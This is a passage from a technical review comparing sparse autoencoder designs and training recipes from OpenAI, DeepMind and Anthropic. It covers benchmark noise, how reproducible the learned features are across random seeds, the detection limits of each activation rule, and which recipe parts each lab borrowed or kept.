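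Both winning designs were developed partly by people who also worked on SAEBench. Karvonen and Nanda helped develop Matryoshka SAEs, and Nanda co-invented BatchTopK. This overlap makes independent confirmation more valuable, though it doesn't make the result wrong. Matryoshka's advantage also depended on the language model. On Pythia-160M, it had no lead in spurious correlation removal, perhaps because such a small model represents concepts such as professions less clearly.

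### Tests with known answers

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data provide some of that confirmation. Each activation has 768 numbers and is the sum of about 34 features drawn from a set of 16,384. Some features tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies, in which one feature is active only when another is, as a feature for golden retrievers would be active only when the one for dogs is. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, but SAEs probably always have fewer latents than that, so the researchers trained SAEs with only 4,096.

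The F1 score measures how reliably each latent fired when its feature was present and stayed off otherwise, with 1 for a perfect detector. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest, at about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were almost identical at L0s of 20 and 25. Classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974, so even the best SAE detected features well below the accuracy the activations allow.

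Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but did badly at finding the true features. It chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. When the researchers made the feature directions overlap more, it explained more of the variance but matched the features less well, because it had learned to use accidental overlaps between directions to reconstruct the activation.

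The L1 design's one success came when the researchers made the strength of each feature vary more. Its decoder directions then matched the true ones better than those of any other design. The best design can therefore depend on how much feature strengths vary, and nobody knows how much they vary in real language models.

The steering test also has something close to a known answer. It uses sentences that mention two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Researchers understand fairly well how GPT-2 small does this, so they can build directions for the relevant information by hand and compare an SAE's latents with them. Gated SAEs consistently steered the model better than ReLU SAEs, and TopK SAEs usually beat Gated ones. A low L0 was a better predictor of steering success than loss recovered was. The test covered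 only one narrow task in one small model, but neither OpenAI nor DeepMind ran it.

Gated SAEs did much worse in *WriteSAE* (May 2026), which applies SAEs to an unusual kind of activation, the internal memory that a recurrent language model updates after every token. BatchTopK and JumpReLU both trained stably on this memory. With a hard on-off gate, all the Gated SAE's latents switched off during the first pass through the data. With a substitute gradient for the gate, L0 got stuck at about 0.5. A smooth gate gave seven times the error at the same L0. Gated SAEs had trained well on ordinary activations, so the problem probably came from the new input or the way the researchers set up the gate.

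Even the two successful designs are hard to compare in this case. BatchTopK had an L0 of 32 and JumpReLU one of about 1,142.

### Why the results are hard to add up

The labs' results may not combine into a reliable ranking, because their experiments differed in ways that could have changed the order. OpenAI found TopK level with Gated on reconstruction, and DeepMind found JumpReLU better than Gated and slightly better than TopK. Together, these findings would seem to put JumpReLU first, TopK second and Gated third.

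The teams scaled the activations differently. OpenAI's team scaled each activation to length one, so every token had about the same influence on the reconstruction error. DeepMind's team scaled the dataset as a whole, which kept the differences in length between tokens. A token whose activation is three times as long as usual can contribute nine times as much squared error. JumpReLU can use extra latents on such a token, but TopK uses a fixed number for every token. DeepMind's set-up may therefore have given JumpReLU an advantage it wouldn't have had in OpenAI's. OpenAI's short training passages may have mattered too, since later tokens need more latents.

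Tuning also affects the results. DeepMind's team tried a range of bandwidths for JumpReLU across models, layers and positions. For TopK, they adopted OpenAI's AuxK loss with 512 dead latents. Anthropic put the main change from each paper into its own training settings, without trying to reproduce the other labs' set-ups. This is a reasonable way to test one idea at a time, but it can handicap a design that needs different settings to work well.

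The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists further mismatches between the Gated and TopK papers. They differ in how they matched dictionary widths, measured accuracy and dealt with dead latents, and their observations about dead latents conflict. The review also discusses end-to-end training, which optimises the SAE to preserve the language model's predictions. The papers on this method and on Gated SAEs each reported about a twofold improvement in sparsity over ReLU with L1, but no matched experiment shows which method is better or whether their gains would add up if combined.

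SAEBench avoids many of these problems by using the same data and much the same settings for every design, but its scores are noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran its tests five times on a single Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. The spread of the scores gives the smallest difference between two SAEs that a single run of each can establish with 95% confidence:

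| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

If one SAE scores 0.72 on single-latent probing and another scores 0.74, one run of each isn't enough to tell which is better. For targeted probe perturbation, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the average score.

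Repeating the tests would reduce this noise, but two of the measures have a worse problem. When Chanin switched off 500 latents at a time, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as training went on, although training should improve an SAE. With only 10 latents switched off, the score for spurious correlation removal still fell in two of four SAEs. Chanin recommends not using either measure to judge SAEs.

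The noise matters most when the designs are similar. Chanin trained four closely related Matryoshka variants with three random seeds each. On many measures, a different variant won with each seed. The rankings of these variants on different measures were also nearly unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.08. The correlation was 0.44 for a more varied set of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with L0s of 50 and 100.

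Two of Matryoshka's five wins on SAEBench were on the measures that Chanin rejects. The other three wins and the result on artificial data are still good evidence that Matryoshka training improves the latents. The evidence for ranking TopK, BatchTopK, Gated and JumpReLU on practical tasks is much weaker, because those designs are more alike. Reconstruction scores are steadier, so the ranking by loss recovered is more likely to be real for these particular SAEs, but it is weak evidence of how useful they are.

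Chanin also worked on SAEBench and *SynthSAEBench*, so much of the outside evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers. At least in the audit, this overlap led to criticism of a benchmark Chanin had helped build.

### Two ways to train JumpReLU

The length of training may be another cause of JumpReLU's third place on SAEBench. In 2025, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wanted a JumpReLU SAE to compare with BatchTopK for *Sparse but Wrong*. In their experience, DeepMind's version needed about 2 billion tokens to train successfully. For roughly the first billion, L0 barely fell and a larger penalty seemed to have no effect, so training looked broken. They had never got this version to work on a small artificial model.

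Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, which had attracted little attention from outside researchers, solved these problems. Raising the penalty lowered L0, as it does with L1, and training didn't need an unusually large number of tokens. The recipe also worked on artificial data, where L0 tended to settle near the true number of active features over a range of penalties, though less consistently than with L1.

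The two researchers then compared Anthropic's JumpReLU SAE with BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They used the classification tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and let each classifier use 16 latents. JumpReLU did better at high L0s. Their explanation is that each JumpReLU latent's threshold stayed near the right value even when too many latents were active overall, whereas raising BatchTopK's L0 target lowers the threshold that all its latents share.

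Nobody has isolated which of Anthropic's changes made training easier. One likely candidate is its wider window for the substitute gradient, which gives each threshold a less noisy signal. Another is its use of the sparsity penalty to train the encoder and decoder as well, so that training can lower L0 by changing them and not only the thresholds.

DeepMind's results are consistent with this account, since its SAEs did well after training on 8 billion tokens, four times the 2 billion that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found necessary. SAEBench trained its SAEs on only 500 million. Karvonen and colleagues found that many measures had reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens, but they checked only TopK and ReLU, so they couldn't have seen whether JumpReLU starts more slowly. JumpReLU might have placed higher with more training or with Anthropic's recipe.

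The same doubt applies to some newer work. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares JumpReLU with ReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at a default budget of 500 million tokens, using DeepMind's bandwidth of 0.001. It sets a target for L0, which may help, but the signal for each threshold still comes from a narrow window. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses another method, setting the initial thresholds from the data and recalibrating them periodically. The label "JumpReLU" in a results table can thus refer to at least three training procedures.

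Switching between these training procedures can change the results more than switching activation rules does. On *SynthSAEBench*'s artificial data, JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed almost identically at moderate L0s. But with a budget of 500 million tokens, whether a JumpReLU SAE trains properly could depend on whether it uses DeepMind's recipe or Anthropic's. A direct test would train JumpReLU SAEs with each recipe, and a BatchTopK SAE, on the same activations and score them at 500 million, 2 billion and 8 billion tokens.

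## Do the designs find different features

Two SAEs can reconstruct activations equally well with different dictionaries, so we have to compare their latents, not just their scores, to tell whether the designs find the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5 million tokens with ones trained on 500 million. The loss recovered differed by only 0.7 percentage points on average, but only 2.2% of the latents trained on less data had a close match among those trained on more.

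### What each activation rule can detect

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case that the designs really differ. It examines the set of activations that turn a latent on. If the latent stands for one concept, this set must match the region where the concept lies, but the activation rule limits the shapes the set can take.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when its pre-activation exceeds a cut-off, so it is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. It can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. Suppose three concepts lie along one direction, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. A cut-off of 2.5 isolates the farthest one, but no single cut-off isolates the middle one.

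OpenAI's TopK encoder has no bias for each latent, so doubling the length of a centred activation doubles every pre-activation without changing which $k$ latents are largest. TopK latents therefore distinguish concepts by direction rather than length. The fixed $k$ suits concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions. Some concepts in language models seem to need only one dimension, but others need more. The days of the week, for example, form a circle, which takes two.

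Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data in which each point belonged to exactly one concept. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU latents detected a concept perfectly (an F1 score of 1) if a flat boundary could separate it from the rest. They scored at most 0.5 on concepts that no flat boundary could separate. TopK latents did about equally well on the two kinds of concept, but not especially well.

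In another test, the five concepts had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a concept's variance only when $k$ was larger than the concept's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU reached 80% for nearly all the concepts at most settings, because they could use more latents for concepts with more dimensions.

The results were similar for a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar. TopK needed a different $k$ to reconstruct each part of speech well, and ReLU and JumpReLU detected different parts of speech best at different sparsity levels. The team also trained SAEs on DINOv2, an image model, using pictures from ten classes. The most specific latents came from the team's own design, SpaDE, which activates a latent according to the distance between the model's activation and a learned point.

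These experiments show that the rules can miss different concepts, but do not measure how often this happens in the labs' SAEs. They used mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a language model's activation usually combines many features. With $k = 64$, a two-dimensional concept may use only two of the 64 active latents, so a mismatch in dimension matters less than when all $k$ active latents represent one concept. None of the tests used a large language model, and the SAEs for the image model had only 200 latents.

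Even if the effect is large, it separates only plain TopK from the other designs. ReLU and JumpReLU have the same kind of boundary, so all of Anthropic's recipes and DeepMind's JumpReLU design suit the same concepts. Hindupur and colleagues did not test Gated SAEs, but a Gated encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder. OpenAI's team used TopK but never justified its fixed number of active latents by claiming that concepts work that way.

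A follow-up, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), divides methods by whether they treat a concept as a direction or as a point. Standard SAEs, including those from all three labs, treat concepts as directions and reconstruct each activation by adding up positive amounts of them. Methods that treat concepts as points instead reconstruct each activation as a weighted average of a few landmark points.

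### How much changes with the random seed

Two SAEs of the same design can also learn different latents, so a difference between designs means little unless it is larger than the difference between SAEs of the same design. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much two such SAEs have in common. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varying only the random starting weights.

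They then paired each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight.

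Latents that recurred in more runs were easier to interpret on average, but many of the unmatched ones also made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description predicted its activations well. Its nearest counterpart in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. Finding this latent in a TopK SAE but not in a JumpReLU SAE would not show that the activation rule caused the difference, because a second TopK run could lack it too.

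The share of matching latents also depends on the SAE's design and settings. It fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or raised $k$, and rose when they trained for longer. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did. ReLU SAEs still shared more than TopK SAEs when sparsity was similar. Earlier studies had found more than 90% agreement between ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, though with smaller dictionaries.

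Paulo and Belrose also learned from DeepMind's team that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Comparisons within that collection can therefore make latents look more stable than they are.

In October 2026, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* added evidence that ReLU latents are more reproducible. The researchers trained four designs but reported matches only for ReLU and BatchTopK. They compared SAEs trained on less data with an SAE of the same design trained on 500 million tokens, using the same definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose:

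| Language model | Training tokens | ReLU latents shared | BatchTopK latents shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50 million | 47% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 million | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 million | 30% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 million | 24% | 2% |
| Pythia-160M | 50 million | 32% | 15% |

The experiment varied the amount of data, not the seed. In two of the three example pairs the researchers describe, the matching latents have the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely by chance, so the SAEs probably started from the same weights. With different seeds, the agreement might have been even lower.

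### Why an L1 penalty makes important latents repeatable

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* offers an explanation for part of this difference. In the middle layers of many language models, a few activation values are so large that a single direction accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance. The researchers ranked each SAE's latents by how much the language model's loss rose when they switched one off. They then checked how many of the top 50 had a similar decoder direction in an SAE trained from another seed:

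| Language model | Variance along the main direction | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 10% | 14% | 12% | 86% | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 56% | 62% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 90% | 90% | 75% | 63% | 95% |

The penalty matters when different combinations of latents can reconstruct the same activation. Suppose an activation has length 10 along the main direction. One latent pointing that way can reconstruct it with an activation of 10. Two latents pointing 60 degrees to either side can also reconstruct it with activations of 10 each, because their sideways parts cancel. TopK allows either solution, as long as both latents fit within its limit on active latents. An L1 penalty favours the single latent, because the total activation is 10 rather than 20.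 Without the penalty, training with different seeds can produce different combinations, and switching off one latent in a combination does a lot of damage because the sideways parts no longer cancel.

Adding an L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 confirmed this. The share of important latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Keeping TopK unchanged but removing the main direction from the SAE's input also raised the share in the affected models, from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. In most of the models, either change affected the top latents far more than replacing TopK with JumpReLU did.

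The labs' recipes may therefore produce different important latents for reasons other than the activation rule. OpenAI centres each activation and scales it to a fixed length, which greatly reduces the dominance of the main direction. Anthropic's tanh penalty hardly grows once a latent is strongly active, so it probably loses some of the stability that L1 provided, although the researchers did not test this. Removing the main direction had little effect on the dictionary as a whole, since 44–68% of all latents recurred with or without it.

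Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), whose work the same paper summarises, found that individual latents often failed to recur, but the subspaces they spanned largely did. Two SAEs could therefore divide the same region of activation space into different latents. Matching latents one by one would count this as a difference in features, even though both SAEs represent nearly the same information.

### What survives a change of design

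*WriteSAE* provides an example of a broad finding that survived a change of design, though the individual latents behind it did not survive even a change of seed. The researchers sorted the latents of their SAEs for the recurrent memory of Qwen3.5-0.8B by how closely each resembled the memory updates on which it was active. Under BatchTopK, the latents formed two groups. "Registers" had a median cosine similarity of 0.26 to the updates, while "bundles" had one of about 0.01. JumpReLU produced the same two groups at a very different sparsity level:

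| | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 32 | about 1,142 |
| Living latents, out of 2,048 | 316 | 2,032 |
| Registers | 222 | 1,259 |
| Bundles | 94 | 773 |
| Registers as a share of living latents | 70% | 62% |

When the researchers retrained the SAE from other seeds, the sizes of the two groups varied by only 4–12%, but fewer than 1% of individual latents had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.9, a stricter cut-off than Paulo and Belrose's 0.7. The researchers could not include a Gated SAE in the comparison because all three attempts to train one had failed.

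The division into two groups is coarse because it rests on a single measurement of each latent. The groups also behaved similarly when the researchers replaced one of the model's updates with a latent's direction. The replacement disturbed the model's predictions less than deleting the update did in 91% of cases for registers and 89% for bundles. BatchTopK and JumpReLU find the same general pattern in the memory, but they could still find different concepts in it.

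### How the sparsity level changes the features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a small example to show why an SAE can mix features when its L0 is too low. Two perpendicular features each have strength 1 when present. The first occurs alone on 40% of tokens, both occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. The SAE can activate only one latent at a time.

A latent that represents only the first feature has an average error of 0.4, because it misses the second whenever both are present. A latent that mixes them in a ratio of 3 to 2 has an average error of about 0.15, so the reconstruction loss favours the mixture. The paper also proves that in a simplified TopK SAE, when $k$ is too low, small changes towards mixing reduce the error. Training would then move away from the correct dictionary even if it started there.

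Features that rarely occur together also get mixed, but with the opposite sign. A latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of "Harry Potter". Steering a model with that latent would also push it away from Harry Potter, and the negative of a feature may not mean anything to the model. In the artificial data with 50 features, an L0 below the true value of 11 damaged every latent, while an L0 of 18 left many intact.

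Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs that latents were mixing features. If many latents contain part of the same feature, their decoder directions become more similar. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average similarity between directions rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used 16 latents also worked best near that level. Most of the open SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. They caution that the similarity measure is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best one.

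In a comparison of BatchTopK with Anthropic's version of JumpReLU, the two designs did about equally badly on classification at low L0s, and the decoder directions within each design were equally similar to one another. At high L0s, JumpReLU's classifiers did better, and BatchTopK's decoder directions became much more similar to one another than JumpReLU's did. At an L0 of 750, some BatchTopK latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

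This suggests that setting L0 too low matters more than the choice between these two rules, but the choice matters more when L0 is too high. The evidence is indirect, because two SAEs can show the same amount of mixing without containing the same latents.

Agreement between seeds is not a good guide to the right L0 either. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement at lower values of $k$, but a loss that favours mixed latents does so for every seed, so SAEs trained from different seeds can agree because they learn the same mixed latents. For the same reason, the greater reproducibility of L1 designs doesn't prove that their latents are closer to the model's real features.

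### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies matches latents across the three labs' full recipes on one language model. To do that, researchers would need to train dictionaries of the same width with Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, OpenAI's TopK recipe and DeepMind's JumpReLU recipe, using the same layer and tokens. They would also need to run each recipe with several seeds and several values of L0, including some above 200. They could then compare the share of latents that match between recipes with the share that match between seeds of one recipe.

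Suppose two TopK runs with different seeds share 42% of their latents, as on Pythia-160M, and two JumpReLU runs share about as many. If a TopK SAE and a JumpReLU SAE share 40%, then changing the design hardly matters more than changing the seed. If they share only 15%, the designs find different latents, and a further test would have to show whether those latents span different subspaces or divide the same ones differently. Repeating the comparison with identical preprocessing would separate the effect of the activation rule from that of scaling the activations.

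The experiment would take less compute if it reused the SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained for SAEBench, which include TopK and JumpReLU SAEs trained on the same tokens in the same order. It would still need new runs with other seeds and with Anthropic's recipe.

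## What each lab borrowed from the others and what it kept

Nobody has compared dictionaries made with the three labs' full recipes, but the labs' papers record where most parts of those recipes came from and which parts each lab left alone for years while it changed the rest. This helps separate choices a lab had reasons for from choices it made early and never revisited.

### Path dependence in economics

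Economists use path dependence to explain why an early choice can outlast its advantages. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David described how QWERTY, a keyboard layout from the 1870s, became the standard. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought machines that most typists could use. Retraining was expensive, so QWERTY's early lead became hard to reverse.

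W. Brian Arthur modelled the process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In a simple version, half of all buyers value technology A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Each earlier buyer of a technology adds 1 to its value. If A happens to get three buyers ahead, it becomes the better choice even for buyers who prefer B, so everyone chooses A from then on. This can happen even if B would have improved more with the same number of users.

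Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that persistence alone proves very little. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) they argued that the evidence for a better keyboard was weak. In a 1995 paper they added that people may keep an early choice because it is as good as any other, or because nobody knew of a better one in time. In their view, an early choice has caused an avoidable loss only if a better option was available, people could have known about it, and switching was worth the cost.

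For SAEs, we can call the harmless case habit and the harmful one lock-in. A part looks like habit if the original reason for it is gone and the lab's own tests show no benefit from it. Lock-in also requires a better alternative that the lab knew about and had the resources to use. A lab's finding that a part helped counts against both.

### Parts that moved between labs

The table lists the main borrowings that the labs acknowledge in their papers:

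| Date | Borrower | Part | Source | What the borrower changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | DeepMind | Decoder lengths fixed at one, bias subtraction, resampling | Anthropic, 2023 | Lowered the learning rate after each resampling, then raised it again |
| April 2024 | DeepMind | Adam without momentum (the running average of past gradients) | Anthropic, February 2024 | Nothing |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | Fixed decoder lengths, gradient correction, starting value of the bias | Anthropic, 2023 | Replaced L1 with TopK |
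| June 2024 | OpenAI | Penalty weighted by decoder length | Anthropic, April 2024 | Used it only in the SAEs it compared with TopK on GPT-4 |
| July 2024 | DeepMind | The same penalty | Anthropic, April 2024 | Used it in one of two Gated versions |
| July 2024 | DeepMind | Encoder that starts as a copy of the decoder | Anthropic, April 2024, and OpenAI, June 2024 | Nothing |
| July 2024 | DeepMind | AuxK, for its TopK comparison | OpenAI, June 2024 | Paired it with a faster, approximate TopK |
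| January 2025 | Anthropic | JumpReLU and its substitute gradient | DeepMind, July 2024 | Widened the window, trained all parameters through it, kept a tanh penalty |
| December 2025 | DeepMind | Kernels that skip zeros | OpenAI, June 2024 | Adapted them to models that span several layers |
| December 2025 | DeepMind | Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders | Anthropic, 2024 | Restricted the crosscoders to four layers and added direct connections to some transcoders |

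It is not always clear which lab an idea came from. In July 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues credited the encoder's starting values to Anthropic alone, but in August, Lieberum and colleagues credited both Anthropic and OpenAI. The two labs were working at the same time, so they may have had the idea independently. Gao and colleagues describe AuxK as similar to Anthropic's ghost grads, so OpenAI used a related form of an idea that Anthropic had dropped by April 2024.

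In one of DeepMind's main results, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found in April 2024 that Gated SAEs needed half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs. Those ReLU SAEs followed Anthropic's 2023 recipe, which Anthropic was already replacing; it published its length-weighted penalty that same month. DeepMind's July comparison used this penalty, but only for a Gated SAE, and included no ReLU SAEs. Gated SAEs did beat Anthropic's April 2024 recipe on loss recovered in SAEBench, so the advantage is real, but its size against that recipe is uncertain.

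Moving a part into another design can require further changes. In comments on the Gated design, Rajamanoharan explained that the length-weighted penalty worked well only if the team let both the penalty and the gate's reconstruction train the decoder, or neither. Training it with the penalty alone probably reopens the scaling loophole, because the penalty can then shorten the decoder vectors while the magnitude path compensates, and the gate's reconstruction cannot push the lengths back up. Rajamanoharan considered the resulting design marginally less accurate at a given L0 but perhaps worth using for its simpler training.

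Anthropic adopted DeepMind's JumpReLU in a January 2025 note whose first author was Tom Conerly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind had earlier thanked Conerly for helping to find errors in their sample code for the method. Anthropic uses the substitute gradient to train every parameter, which DeepMind had already tried and reported worked less well than using it only for the thresholds. This is a real technical disagreement, but both findings may be right, since Anthropic uses a much wider window and a different penalty.

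Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders are larger borrowings because they change what the network reconstructs. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on the activations of several layers at once, so that one latent can represent a feature that persists across layers. A cross-layer transcoder predicts the outputs of neuron layers from their inputs, and each latent can contribute to the predicted outputs of the layer it reads from and all later layers.

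These models take a lot of compute because their decoders connect each layer to itself and every later layer, which makes 351 connections in a 26-layer model. McDougall and colleagues used a version of OpenAI's kernels so that the amount of arithmetic grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, not its square. They also saved time by initializing the weights from trained single-layer SAEs, skipping latents that closely resembled one already chosen from an earlier layer.

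DeepMind's team also checked one of Anthropic's reasons for using cross-layer transcoders. On one test prompt for a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than single-layer transcoders to account for the same share of the influence on the model's prediction. This agrees with Anthropic's earlier finding.

### Parts that stayed in place

| Part | Kept by | Period | The lab's own evidence |
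|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder lengths fixed at one | DeepMind | April 2024 to December 2025 | No effect on accuracy at a given L0 with JumpReLU |
| Bias subtraction before the encoder | DeepMind | April 2024 to December 2025 | No effect or a small improvement |
| Adam without momentum | DeepMind | April 2024 to December 2025 | A slight improvement |
| Threshold window of 0.001 | DeepMind | July 2024 to December 2025 | A good compromise in tests on several models and layers |
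| TopK with AuxK | OpenAI | 2024 to 2025 | Lower error than ReLU and few dead latents |
| Penalty weighted by decoder length | Anthropic | April 2024 to January 2025 | Believed to be the most important change of April 2024 |

The clearest example of habit is DeepMind's rule that every decoder vector has length one. In February 2024, Anthropic suggested letting the lengths fall below one, which can help distinguish useful latents from unproductive ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind kept them at one "for the sake of simplicity", which was reasonable while their design still used an L1 penalty. JumpReLU made the constraint unnecessary, but DeepMind kept it, with no measurable harm.

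The constraint also comes with Anthropic's gradient correction, which keeps unwanted length changes out of Adam's running averages. With momentum turned off, Adam averages only the squared gradients, so the correction has fewer averages to protect.

The activation rules may explain why fixing the length of decoder vectors helped Gao and colleagues slightly but made no difference at DeepMind. When every decoder vector has length one, a latent's activation equals the size of its contribution, so TopK keeps the latents that contribute most. If the lengths could vary, a latent with a large activation and a short decoder vector could displace one that contributes more. JumpReLU should avoid this problem because it compares each latent only with its own threshold, which can adapt to any scale.

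DeepMind had better reasons for keeping the bias subtraction. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues removed it, results stayed the same or got slightly worse, depending on the model and layer. Anthropic's published recipes have omitted the subtraction since April 2024. The finished SAEs don't differ in this respect, because DeepMind merges the subtracted bias into the encoder's bias before release.

DeepMind's team turned off momentum in the Adam optimizer because Anthropic's February 2024 update recommended doing so and their own tests supported this. Anthropic's next two recipes use ordinary momentum again, but DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 still doesn't use it.

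The narrow threshold window is harder to judge. Rajamanoharan wrote that with a batch of 4,096 tokens, hardly any activations fall inside it. He suspected that it was too narrow for some latents and too wide for others, but the team had no reliable way to give each latent its own width. Anthropic's much wider window, which seems to make training easier, became public in January 2025, so DeepMind could have tried it before Gemma Scope 2. But the narrow window matters less to a lab that trains on billions of tokens, and it is not clear that a wider one would have produced better SAEs at that scale.

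OpenAI's continued use of TopK comes closer to lock-in. Wang and colleagues still used it for GPT-4o in 2025 and referred readers to the 2024 paper for details, although BatchTopK had by then removed the fixed per-token limit that OpenAI had criticised. But the known gains from BatchTopK are modest, and the team wanted to explain a model's misbehaviour rather than improve reconstruction. Switching would also have added work, since OpenAI's processors would have had to compare candidates across tokens as well as across the dictionary.

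One of OpenAI's AuxK settings, the number of dead latents to train on each token, looks more like habit. Gao and colleagues recommend a power of two close to half the number of entries in an activation, and they chose 512 for GPT-2 small, which has 768 entries. Wang and colleagues also used 512 for GPT-4o, although its activations are almost certainly much wider. This probably did little harm, because the 2024 paper found that training was not very sensitive to the setting.

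Anthropic's penalty still needs to be weighted by decoder length, because otherwise training could lower it by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors. Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 and a decoder vector of length 1. Under the January 2025 recipe, its penalty before multiplying by $\lambda_S$ is $\tanh(4 \times 2)$, or almost exactly 1. If the penalty ignored decoder length, training could reduce the activation to 0.1, lengthen the decoder vector to 20 and lower the threshold to match. The latent's contribution would still be 2, but its penalty would fall to $\tanh(0.4)$, about 0.38.

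It is less clear why Anthropic preferred tanh to DeepMind's count when it adopted the rest of JumpReLU. The January 2025 note mentions the difference without giving a reason. Anthropic says in both that note and its April 2024 update that it had not tested every choice separately. Without such tests, outsiders cannot tell which parts of the design are useful. OpenAI's 2024 paper has the best evidence of this kind, since the team varied the starting weights, AuxK, the encoder bias and the decoder constraint in turn. But the team ran these tests on GPT-2 small, and the results may not hold for much larger models.

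### Hardware, people and goals

Some design choices suit the way a lab trains its SAEs. DeepMind splits large dictionaries across several processors. With JumpReLU, each processor can determine which of its own latents are active without data from the others, while TopK requires a comparison across the whole dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues found that this split needed very little communication between processors.

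Storing activations also let DeepMind use less compute to try many values of $\lambda$ and keep the SAEs with useful L0s. OpenAI didn't have enough compute to train its largest dictionary to convergence even once, so choosing L0 in advance was much more valuable to OpenAI. The labs could therefore have agreed about features and still preferred different ways of controlling sparsity.

Many of the smaller choices probably came from existing code. McDougall and colleagues adapted the software from the first Gemma Scope and largely kept its training method, including the learning rate, batch size and starting thresholds. Replacing a setting that seemed to work would have required new tests for little expected benefit. They changed the parts related to problems they wanted to solve, using a target for L0, a penalty on frequent latents and Matryoshka training.

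People carried ideas between labs too. The field is so small that the same parts can appear in several labs because a few people know them well. In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs, and its own team had 17 people. Callum McDougall, who led Gemma Scope 2, also co-wrote *Scaling Monosemanticity* and a 2025 Anthropic paper that used cross-layer transcoders. Hoagy Cunningham led one of the two original SAE papers of 2023 while working outside the large labs, then helped write Anthropic's January 2025 recipe.

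Public release is a weaker explanation for what the labs kept. DeepMind, which has the most outside users to consider, could stop constraining decoder vectors to length one during training without affecting anyone who uses the finished SAEs. It already converts its SAEs into a simpler form before release, and it could rescale the vectors to length one at the same point, as Anthropic does.

The labs' goals better explain the larger borrowings. DeepMind adopted crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders because it wanted others to be able to trace computations through a whole model, which is harder with separate SAEs when a feature spans several layers. Wang and colleagues needed only one dictionary at one layer to find latents that changed after fine-tuning, so they had less reason to adopt either method.

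### From lab recipes to library settings

Outside researchers can now choose among the labs' designs by changing a few lines of code. *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the training guide for the free software library SAELens, covers seven designs. A researcher can switch between them while keeping the same language model, text, learning rate and batch size. Another library, dictionary_learning, which Sam Marks released in 2023, offers a similar choice.

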